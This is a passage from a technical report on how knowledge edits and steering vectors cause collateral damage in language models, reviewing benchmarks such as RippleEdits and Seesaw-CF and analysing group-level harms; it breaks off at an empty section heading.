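A model can also reply in the wrong language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* with the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the language the user wanted. Llama 3 70B passed 100% of the time for English prompts and 0% for Korean ones, while its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 98.5% and 100%. A multiple-choice test would miss this failure because the model only has to pick a letter. The formulas for accuracy also work for pass rates. For example, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would lower the pass rate by 100 points for Korean speakers and raise it by 1.5 points for English speakers. Edits might cause smaller changes of this kind, since *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a vector can change a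 model's output language, and that strong steering can also distort the meaning.

Even a good set of automatic scores may miss what native speakers notice. Marchisio and colleagues found that quantising one large model lowered its automatic scores by 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French, while human raters reported drops of 16.0% and 16.6%. The raters saw different prompts and chose between pairs of responses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to ignore. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) later tested a different quantisation method on Llama 3.3 70B and found no disproportionate loss in languages other than English. However, it relied on automatic scores, and it acknowledges that it would be difficult to judge how natural the text sounds without native speakers.

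## Where does the damage from a knowledge edit go?

A knowledge edit should change some answers besides the one the developer meant to change. If an edit changes a model's answer about who someone's mother is, its answers about that person's siblings should usually change too, but its answer about the person's birthday should stay the same. Changes in related facts are called ripple effects. An edit can therefore fail by leaving related facts out of date or by damaging facts that should have stayed fixed. Both failures give users wrong answers, but they need different tests. The specificity score described earlier counts every changed answer as a fault, so on closely related facts it would penalise correct ripple effects.

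### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for both failures. Its edits are based on facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (France, capital, Paris). The 2,000 "recent" edits insert true facts that changed in Wikidata after July 2022, too late for the models to have learned them. The 1,000 "random" edits concern subjects that range from obscure to well documented, and the 1,000 "popular" edits concern subjects with some of the most viewed pages on Wikipedia. The random and popular edits insert false facts, made by replacing the object with another of the same type, such as Paris with London.

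The researchers wrote rules by hand for what should follow from a change to each of 54 relations. Software then used the rules to generate about 19–27 questions per edit, under six criteria. The examples below come from an edit that gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Example question | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes to Prince |
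| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Changes to include Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Changes to include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name)? | Changes to include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
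| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to work out the weight changes) on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. As a baseline, they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They also ran this baseline on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows the scores for LLaMA 7B, in percent.

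| Criterion | Recent, ROME | Recent, prompt | Random, ROME | Random, prompt | Popular, ROME | Popular, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 16.7 | 59.6 | 54.3 | 71.1 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 74.8 | 35.5 | 73.8 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 85.0 | 49.5 | 80.3 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
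| Preservation | 97.6 | 99.5 | 17.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 69.6 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 60.8 | 82.8 | 48.7 | 82.5 | 49.4 | 81.3 |

Relation specificity is the clearest measure of damage here. The model answered all of these questions correctly before editing, so a score of 20.6% means that an edit to a popular subject removed, on average, nearly four in five of its correct answers about that subject's other properties. With the new fact in the prompt, it lost about one in five. Preservation on random edits is even lower, at 17.8%, but that score is less reliable because the benchmark has fewer than one such question for every two random edits.

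Results for the other models were similar. Averaged over the six criteria, the weight-editing methods scored 39–71% on the three sets of edits, and the prompt scored 70–90%. ROME did better on larger models, but size alone didn't solve the problem, since, with the prompt, LLaMA 7B did about as well as GPT-3 on two of the three sets.

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA and found that most were new errors. The model kept its old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%.

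These scores are out of date, because both the models and the editing methods have changed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran 100 of the popular edits on newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, each score covers only the edits that worked on that model, so the models were tested on different questions. The one comparison that held the edits constant had only eight or nine left, which is too few to show whether ripple effects have improved.

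### Other facts about the same subject

ROME scores low on relation specificity but does well on CounterFact's neighbour questions. These results are compatible because the neighbour questions are about other subjects, while relation specificity covers other properties of the subject that the developer edited.

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of fact directly. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts that linked 200 entities through 50 relations, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. After they edited facts with ROME, facts about other subjects with the same relation survived more than 99% of the time, but other facts about the edited subject survived only 17–57%. Models with more layers lost more of these other facts about the edited subject.

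ROME's formula gives a reason to expect this, because all questions about the edited subject produce similar keys. In one six-layer model, the average shift was 19.2 for facts that shared the subject and 3.8 for facts that shared the relation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two shifts were much closer (5.9 and 4.7) in the 24-layer model that lost the most facts about the edited subject.

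Among facts about the same subject, those with relations similar to the edited one were more likely to break. If this holds in real models, an edit to someone's place of birth would be more likely to break the fact about their place of death than the one about their profession. Takahashi and colleagues also found that editing a well-connected subject lowered overall accuracy more. When a few subjects had most of the connections, as in real data, the correlation between a subject's number of connections and the drop in accuracy was 0.82–0.94. This is partly because a subject with more connections has more facts that can break.

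The study used only one editing method and made-up names of one token each, but its results agree with those of RippleEdits. Together they suggest that when a developer uses ROME to correct one novelist's birthplace, the edit is much more likely to damage other facts about that novelist than facts about other novelists. A developer who checked only the other novelists would probably miss most of the damage.

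### Facts that look alike inside the model

Damage can also reach facts about other subjects, and several studies have tried to predict which ones. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure called GradSim. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the gradient of the answer's probability shows how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the gradients for two facts, $x$ and $y$:

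$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

A GradSim value near 1 means that the same weight changes would affect both answers in the same way. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well the model updated related facts that should change with the edit.

GradSim also helps explain some odd errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both. The models sometimes answered "Syria" even when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. Edits made in one language often failed to carry over to another, where GradSim was close to zero.

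The most important result for this report is that Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with GradSim on preservation and relation specificity, where answers should stay fixed. GradSim may therefore help predict whether the intended ripple effects will occur, but it is little help in finding the damage.

A newer measure, CLaRE, seems better suited to that. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compare the activations that two facts produce in one middle layer:

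$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

The paper applied five editing methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and measured how much the predictions changed for facts that hadn't been edited. CLaRE had a rank correlation of 0.70–0.92 with the size of the change, compared with 0.31–0.69 for GradSim. Some of the affected facts had no obvious connection with the edit. In the paper's illustration, an update about politics changes an answer about music.

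A developer can calculate CLaRE before making an edit, so it could help them choose which facts to test. But it predicts how much an answer's probability will move, not whether the answer will become wrong. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations, so CLaRE might predict less well on facts picked at random.

Other evidence, though mixed, also suggests that similarity inside the model matters more than links in a database. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) tracked the perplexity of facts in GPT-2 XL, which rises when the model finds a fact less likely. After 200 closely connected MEMIT edits, perplexity rose by 1.2 for the facts most similar to the edited ones and fell by 0.8 for facts with no similarity link to them. When facts were grouped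 by distance in the database instead, perplexity rose most for unconnected facts, the opposite of what would be expected if damage spread along database links. But after 50 scattered ROME edits, perplexity rose by nearly 1,000 for similar and dissimilar facts alike, probably because the whole model was breaking down.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, found a clearer pattern for unlearning, which tries to make a model forget a topic. All eight methods they tested on Llama 3 8B did less damage the further a subject was from the topic. The pattern varied by method but was nearly identical across four models. Removing a topic is a broader change than correcting a fact, so this is only indirect evidence about knowledge edits.

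### Are well-known facts safer?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found that edits damaged popular facts more than obscure ones among those the model already knew, even though models learn obscure facts less well. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and inserted false ones into four recent models with 2 to 31 billion weights, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. To insert them, they fine-tuned a small set of added weights, which is a less precise method than ROME. They then asked the models about facts up to five links away.

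Pooled across the four models, about 36% of answers that had been right became wrong. Confusion between similar names explained few of these errors, because pairs with nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the total. In all four models, right answers became wrong more often when the answer was a popular entity, meaning one that many facts in the network point to. Edits to popular facts also tended to cause more errors, though this pattern was noisy in three of the models.

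Here "popular" describes the answer to a question, not its subject. The nationality of an obscure village mayor counts as a popular fact if the answer is "United States". So the result doesn't show that questions about famous people are the most fragile, and some facts about little-known people might even be at high risk.

### Representation shattering

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2024) offers an explanation of why a small edit can do so much damage. The researchers trained a two-layer model on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in three rings, such as which entity is two places clockwise from another. The model's activations also formed rings, and the model could work out facts it had never seen in training. When they used ROME to move one entity to a new position, the edit distorted the ring in the activations, and the model got facts that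 depended on the ring's shape wrong.

They measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}$$

Each $D$ is a table of distances between activations, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If no activations move, $R$ is zero. False edits that moved an entity by one place gave an $R$ of about 1.8 and lowered accuracy on facts seen in training by about 2 points. Those that moved it by two places gave an $R$ of 21–22 and lowered accuracy by about 67 points. Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average. Across those corrections, $R$ accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss.

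Nishi and colleagues then used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B. As they moved the months further from their true positions, the ring of months in the activations became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

This is good evidence that distortion and damage occur together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. A more drastic edit could cause both, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved the causal link. The losses in the small model are also weak evidence of how large the losses would be in a large one. Still, the theory usefully suggests that the content of an edit matters as well as the method. Moving a city to a neighbouring country might do less harm than moving it to another continent, even if both edits change a single fact.

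### How damage grows with the number of edits

Developers would rarely make only one correction, and early methods worked poorly for many edits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found that with most methods, Llama 2 7B kept its general abilities for fewer than 20 successive edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or a similar method, the models they tested replied to everything with an empty string or random characters. ROME damaged larger models less. Knowledge, maths, reasoning and reading declined to roughly the same extent, which suggests that the edits damaged the models as a whole.

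Newer methods allow many more edits before a model loses its general abilities. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with MEMIT and three later methods fell to near zero on tests of language understanding within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided collapse through all 20,877 edits in the dataset. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that Llama 3 kept its general abilities through 10,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that three methods, including UltraEdit, largely preserved general abilities over long runs of edits, while others collapsed.

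Collapse seems to happen mainly because small changes to the weights add up. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), methods that ignore previous edits make the weights grow without limit, and language understanding drops substantially within a few hundred edits. Methods that account for previous edits can last for thousands of edits. The most stable of these, which make a series of edits equivalent to one large batch, preserved language understanding after 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) adds that collapse accompanies damage to the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effects, where general abilities are concentrated.

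A model that avoids collapse can still be harmed unevenly. Even with norm anchoring, scores declined noticeably on one language test, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, while most others stayed stable. These tests give overall scores, which can't show which groups lose most.

Long runs of edits can also undo earlier corrections. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) edited cultural facts in Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text. Accuracy fell sharply by 50 edits and was near zero for two methods by 250. Methods that change the model's weights scored considerably higher on the last quarter of the edits than on the first. If a developer corrected facts about one country in January and another in June, people who relied on the January corrections might lose them.

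### Does the type of question matter?

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Why" Has the Least Side Effect on Model Editing*, sorted questions from news quizzes into eight types, such as "who", "where" and "why". They used MEMIT to edit the answers to 80 questions of each type, and measured the effect on school science tests.

When LLaMA 2 7B was edited one question at a time, its average score fell to around 50% after five edits, whatever type of question was edited. After ten edits, it fell much further for "which" and "what" questions. The other types caused this second drop later, except for "why" questions, which never did. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers to "why" questions are full sentences, which are closer to the text the model trained on, while most other answers are names or numbers. Editing several questions together delayed the second drop.

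In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, scores fell straight to their lowest level for every type, so the pattern may not carry over to other models. The types also describe the questions that the researchers edited, not the ones that the edits damaged, so the study can't show whether people who ask "where" questions lose more than people who ask "why" questions.

### From damaged facts to harmed people

These studies sort damage by relation, entity, similarity or question type, and none of them measures it for groups of users. To make that link, a developer needs to know who asks about the damaged facts. Let $s_u(f)$ be the share of user group $u$'s questions that ask about fact $f$, and let $d(f)$ be 1 if the edit turns a right answer about $f$ into a wrong one and 0 otherwise. The share of the group's questions that the edit breaks is then

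$$L_u = \sum_f s_u(f)\, d(f)$$

Suppose an edit breaks 30% of a model's answers about Nigerian politics and nothing else. If the topic makes up 10% of questions from users in Nigeria and 0.1% of questions from everyone else, the edit breaks 3 in 100 answers for users in Nigeria and 3 in 10,000 for everyone else. The same damaged facts therefore do 100 times as much harm per question to users in Nigeria.

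The calculation assumes that a fact breaks for everyone or for no one, which may be wrong if groups phrase questions differently. The shares are also hard to obtain without usage logs. Public data on interest in a topic may be of limited help. For example, Zhang and colleagues checked their measure of popularity against Wikipedia page views, but total views for an entity don't show who the readers are.

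RippleEdits and the study by Zhang and colleagues both count only facts that the model knew before the edit. This is the right way to isolate new damage, but it leaves out many obscure facts. LLaMA could answer 87% of the RippleEdits questions for popular edits and 49% for random ones. Such a test would include fewer of the questions asked by people who ask mostly about poorly documented places or communities, so evidence of a serious loss among the facts the model did know could come from very few cases.

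Damage is easier to link to subject groups, because a fact about a person already identifies its subject. A developer who knows the nationality or profession of the people in the test questions can split the results by those attributes without knowing anything about the users.

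## Do knowledge edits damage facts about some groups more than others?

Knowledge edits can damage facts about one group much more than another, but which group is most affected depends on the edit. The best evidence comes from Seesaw-CF, a dataset that Halevy and colleagues built from CounterFact by adding questions about people whose race, region and gender they had recorded. After they used MEND to edit facts about people's citizenship, the model's confidence in citizenship facts fell sharply for East Asian and Black people but only slightly for white people. With MEMIT, it fell slightly for white people and for no other racial group.

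### What Seesaw-CF tests

Seesaw-CF has 3,516 test cases. Each starts with an edit that gives a real person a false field of work, citizenship, native language, place of birth or gender. Halevy and colleagues then tested the edited model with three kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt tests | Example edit | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same property of other people (1,250 cases) | Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's native language, from Dutch to English | "The mother tongue of Barack Obama is" |
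| Another property of the same person (2,266 cases) | Lee Alvin DuBridge's gender, from male to female | "Lee Alvin DuBridge's field of work is" |
| Open-ended text about the same person (drawn from both sets) | Either of the above | The person's name and "is", which the model continues for up to 100 tokens |

They tested three editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights: MEND, MEMIT, and fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights can change. For four other models (Llama 2, Mistral, and a version of each tuned to follow instructions), the results by group cover only MEMIT.

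### How the confidence score works

Suppose a developer changes Stieltjes's native language in a model from Dutch to English. Seesaw-CF then tests the model on other people whose native language is English, such as Obama. For them, the right answer is "English" and the wrong answer is "Dutch", which the edit replaced. Halevy and colleagues chose these people because a real change to one Dutch speaker might conceivably apply to other Dutch speakers, but it should not affect people whose native language was already English.

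The model's margin is the probability it gives the right answer minus the probability it gives the wrong one:

$$M = P(\text{right answer}) - P(\text{wrong answer})$$

The score is the change in that margin:

$$D = M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}$$

For example, suppose the original model gives "English" a probability of 0.60 and "Dutch" 0.02, a margin of 0.58. If the edited model gives them 0.55 and 0.03, the margin is 0.52 and the score is −0.06. A group's score is the average of its members' scores.

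A negative score means the model became less confident in the right answer. The paper's main text is confusing about the sign because it also mentions negative log probabilities, which would reverse it, and uses inconsistent notation for the right and wrong answers. The appendix captions make the direction clear.

In the example, the model still prefers "English" after the edit. The score can therefore fall significantly without any answer becoming wrong, so it can't be converted into a group accuracy gap or a negative flip rate.

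The score can also rise when an edit does damage. If the edit made the model call everyone a native English speaker, for example, Obama's score would go up. CounterFact's neighbour questions would reveal this error, because they concern people for whom the old answer is true. In one of the oddest results, GPT-J's scores rose by about 0.9 or more for every racial group tested after gender edits with MEND. The score can't show whether the model got better at answering questions about gender or started giving everyone the new gender.

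### Which groups lost confidence?

The table shows the average scores for GPT-J by race. An asterisk marks a statistically significant fall, and a dash means the data included nobody from that group. The table omits edits to gender and field of work because neither caused a significant fall.

| Edited property and method | East Asian | South Asian | Black | Latine | Jewish | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
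| Language, fine-tuning | 0.00 | −0.05* | −0.02* | 0.02 | −0.01* | −0.05* |
| Language, MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Language, MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.04* | 0.03 | −0.01* | −0.02* |
| Citizenship, fine-tuning | −0.03* | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01* | −0.02* |
| Citizenship, MEND | −0.22* | −0.03 | −0.10* | −0.09 | 0.03 | −0.03* |
| Citizenship, MEMIT | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01* |
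| Birthplace, fine-tuning | −0.03 | – | −0.10* | −0.07* | −0.12* | −0.12* |
| Birthplace, MEND | −0.01 | – | −0.13* | −0.08* | −0.16* | −0.15* |
| Birthplace, MEMIT | 0.13 | – | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With MEND, scores for East Asian people fell most after citizenship edits but barely fell after birthplace edits, which lowered scores most for Jewish and white people. The editing method mattered just as much, since birthplace edits lowered scores for every group with fine-tuning and MEND but raised them for every group with MEMIT.

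The results by region vary in the same way. After citizenship edits with MEND, scores fell by 0.28 for people from East Asia and 0.20 for people from Africa, compared with 0.02 for people from North America. After language edits with MEMIT, scores fell most for people from Western Europe (0.08) and the Middle East (0.07), and rose for people from Africa and South Asia. Two tables in the appendix give mostly opposite signs for MEMIT's other regional results on GPT-J. The positive version is probably right because it matches the results by race and gender.

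Men and women had similar scores. The largest gap between them in GPT-J followed citizenship edits with MEND, which lowered the score by 0.096 for men and 0.083 for women.

For MEMIT, Halevy and colleagues also counted the pairings of a group with an edited property in which each model's confidence fell significantly. Mistral-instruct had the most, with 10 of 30 pairings by race (33%), 9 of 35 by region (26%) and 3 of 8 by gender (38%). All three gender pairings concerned men. These are percentages of pairings, not of people or answers, and the totals include 12 pairings with no data. The falls were also small, with no significant fall in the Llama and Mistral models larger than 0.015.

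| Significant falls with MEMIT | GPT-J | Llama 2 | Llama 2-chat | Mistral | Mistral-instruct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| East Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jewish | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| South Asian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Latine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| White | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Halevy and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that edited models became less confident "in properties for Asian and African subjects". The citizenship results for MEND fit that summary well and include the largest falls in the study, but they come from one method, one property and one model, GPT-J, the oldest of the five. The MEMIT results across all five models are probably the reverse of what someone who read only the abstract would expect. MEMIT caused eight significant falls each for North America and Western Europe, four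 for Africa, and two each for East Asia and South Asia.

These counts may understate the harm to small groups, because a small fall is easier to detect in a large group. After citizenship edits with MEND, for instance, a fall of 0.03 for white people was significant, while a fall of 0.09 for Latine people wasn't. The asterisks show only that a group's score fell below zero. To claim that an edit harmed one group more than another, a researcher would need to test the difference between the two groups' scores.

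### Other facts about the same person

When the prompt asked about another property of the edited person, Halevy and colleagues measured accuracy instead of confidence. The model was correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than every other candidate, out of 2 genders, 90 countries or 219 fields of work. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in percent.

| Edited property | Tested property | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
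|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 23.7 | 16.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Birthplace | Field of work | 21.8 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 12.3 |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18.1 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 27.9 | 26.8 | 11.2 | 20.1 |
| Birthplace | Gender | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Citizenship | Gender | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Field of work | Gender | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

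The gender edits severely damaged GPT-J's recall of people's field of work. Before the edits, it gave the correct field for nearly one person in four. Afterwards, it did so for about one in 14 with MEMIT and one in 56 with MEND. Yet the average over all seven rows fell only from 55.8% to 50.3% with MEMIT, because the questions about gender stayed easy. This agrees with RippleEdits, where other facts about the edited person were also the most fragile.

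These figures aren't split by race, region or gender, so they don't show whether an edit to a woman's record does more damage than the same edit to a man's. Most of the people edited were white men because the original list came from CounterFact, so the gender edits were mostly from male to female. The model may have become less accurate about these people's fields of work partly because it associates women with different work, but checking this would require testing the reverse edit.

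### Open-ended text

Three volunteers in the US compared 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. For each of seven flaws, including sexism and xenophobia, they marked 1 if the text from after the edit showed more of it, −1 if the text from before did, and 0 if there was no difference.

Sexism rose sharply after gender edits, with an average mark of 0.51, meaning that the share of marks for "more sexist after" exceeded the share for "more sexist before" by 51 percentage points. After citizenship edits, the average mark for xenophobia was 0.17, and religious content (0.08), racism (0.06) and classism (0.05) showed smaller but significant rises. Edits to field of work caused no significant change in any of the flaws.

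Some of the texts were bizarre. After an edit changed the physicist Arthur Schawlow's gender to female, the model described him as "a female cat". After another edit changed the sixteenth-century theologian Josias Simmler's citizenship to stateless, the model called him a former guard at Auschwitz. Halevy and colleagues point out that to keep a model up to date, a developer would have to change a transgender woman's recorded gender, and that edits like these could make the model write about her in dehumanising ways.

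Descriptions of people as animals or objects are clearly a fault, but the rise in sexism is harder to interpret. Most of the gender edits changed men to women, and most of the citizenship edits changed Europeans to citizens of countries in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. If GPT-J already wrote in a sexist way about women, its text about a man would become more sexist once it described him as a woman, even if the edit damaged nothing else. It would be better to compare the edited model's text with the unedited model's text about real women in the same field. The volunteers also knew which text came from the edited model and what the edit was, which could have influenced their marks.

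Halevy and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 mark all 59,520 pairs of texts, covering both MEMIT and fine-tuning. Its marks showed a similar rise in xenophobia with MEMIT (0.19), but almost no rise in sexism (0.005). They agreed with at least one of the three volunteers 84–99% of the time, depending on the flaw, which is a lenient standard because the volunteers sometimes disagreed with one another.

### What else could explain the differences?

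Halevy and colleagues assigned people to races and regions based on the ethnic group that Wikidata lists for each person. But Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, found an ethnic group listed for only 1.2% of 6.5 million people, and statistical tests suggested that the gaps weren't random. African Americans, Han Chinese people, Ashkenazi Jews and Euro-Americans made up about two thirds of the entries. So the "white" people in such a test are those whose ethnicity an editor chose to record, and they may not be typical of white people in Wikidata. Gender is a more reliable category, since about 80% of people have an entry for it.

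Researchers also differ in how they sort ethnic groups into races. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, also did this by hand, but they treated Middle Eastern people as a race and had no separate Jewish category, while Halevy and colleagues had a Jewish category but no Middle Eastern one. Some groups can be small. Only 2.4% of the people Shaik and colleagues classified were Middle Eastern, and 1.2% were Hispanic or Latino. Region has a further problem in Seesaw-CF because it is derived from ethnicity, so a person listed as Han Chinese would count as East Asian even if they had lived in London all their life.

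Country of citizenship may matter more than race. Of the 90 entries in Seesaw-CF's full list of citizenships, 77 are in Europe, six in Asia and two in Africa. Because the test uses people who really hold the new citizenship, the large losses for East Asian people may depend on a few countries. When Halevy and colleagues split MEND's citizenship results by continent, GPT-J's confidence stayed fairly high for North American citizens of every race. This suggests that differences in citizenship caused at least part of the gap between races.

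How widely known an answer is could also matter, since Zhang and colleagues found that facts with popular answers were more fragile, even after edits to obscure facts. If the right answer for people in one group is more often a popular one, such as "United States", their facts could be more likely to break. GPT-J's confidence about North American citizens doesn't fit this pattern, though Zhang and colleagues used a different editing method and much newer models. Researchers could compare people from different groups who share the same right answer, so that neither the country nor its popularity could explain a gap.

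The edits were also unusually drastic. All were false, and Halevy and colleagues deliberately chose new values far from the truth, such as citizenship on another continent or a job in another broad area of work. A developer would more often correct an error or record a real change. Nishi and colleagues found that false edits did more damage when they moved an entity further, so Seesaw-CF may overstate the harm from ordinary corrections.

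The exact figures are also an unreliable guide to current systems. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 2 from 2023, and newer editing methods are more stable than MEMIT over long runs of edits. The much smaller falls in the Llama and Mistral models are only somewhat reassuring, because they come from MEMIT, which also caused the smallest falls of the three methods on GPT-J for citizenship and birthplace. Halevy and colleagues give no comparable results by group for MEND on the Llama and Mistral models. The scores also cover only the groups that the facts are about, so they don't show whether users from those groups would get worse answers.

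### Is there a newer test?

A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of Seesaw-CF and no newer test that measures damage from knowledge edits separately for each subject group, although one may exist. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions bias against demographic groups, but only as a finding of earlier research. Newer work, such as *SCAN* (2026), which proposes a method for long runs of edits, still relies on single overall scores for specificity.

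Such averages can be a poor guide to harm by group. Of the three methods that Halevy and colleagues tested, MEND had the best overall specificity on CounterFact but caused the largest losses for East Asian and Black people. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found that even the overall ranking of methods changed with the metric and the number of facts edited at once. So a method that looks fairest in one test might not be fairest in another.

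Newer methods of preventing damage need the same check. Zhang and colleagues reduced forgetting by training models to keep their original behaviour on a small set of popular facts while learning new ones. This might protect some groups' facts better than others', but they didn't split their results by group.

A larger test should now be possible. *UniEdit* (2025) provides 311,000 entries based on Wikidata, each with an edit, a question whose answer should change and a question whose answer should not. It reports results by field of knowledge. A researcher could select the entries about people and split those by gender or citizenship, which Wikidata records far more often than ethnicity. Kronk found a citizenship for 38% of people, but about 53% of the citizenships listed were in Western Europe or North America. A random sample would therefore still contain too few people from many other countries.

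## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes many others. A knowledge edit mostly affects people who ask about the edited fact or something close to it. But developers usually apply a steering vector to every response, so its side effects can reach anyone who uses the model. Researchers have measured these side effects across dozens of behaviours, but almost never for separate groups of users.

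### Early experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

An early study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), used a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic had already trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into millions of directions called features. Many features seem to match recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The study steered with 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics.

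Anthropic varied the steering strength from −20 to 20, where negative values suppress the feature. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy on MMLU or on a set of medical research questions, and this range was about the same for all 29 features. Outside this range, accuracy dropped sharply. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which Claude had to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for awareness of gender bias at strength 5, it chose "she" and added a comment about nursing as a historically female profession. At strength 12, it wrote about primary school teachers instead of the nurse.

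Steering within the range that spared general ability still had other side effects. Anthropic also ran BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in nine categories, including age, gender and disability. Raising the same gender-related feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%, although the feature has no obvious connection with age. These are probably percentage points, since Anthropic elsewhere describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a 25% decrease. Both figures compare the two ends of the range, so the change from the unsteered model may be smaller.

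Steering changed political answers in similarly odd ways. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9 points. One likely reason is that a feature's label describes the text in which the feature is active, which may differ from the effect of turning it up. Two other features, which represented neutrality and multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, though the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

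Prompts had side effects too. When Durmus and colleagues told Claude that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time, compared with 51% when told it generally opposed abortion. So steering isn't the only method whose effects spread from one topic to another. The study was small and noisy, with five multiple-choice tests and ten sampled answers per question.

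### A matrix of side effects

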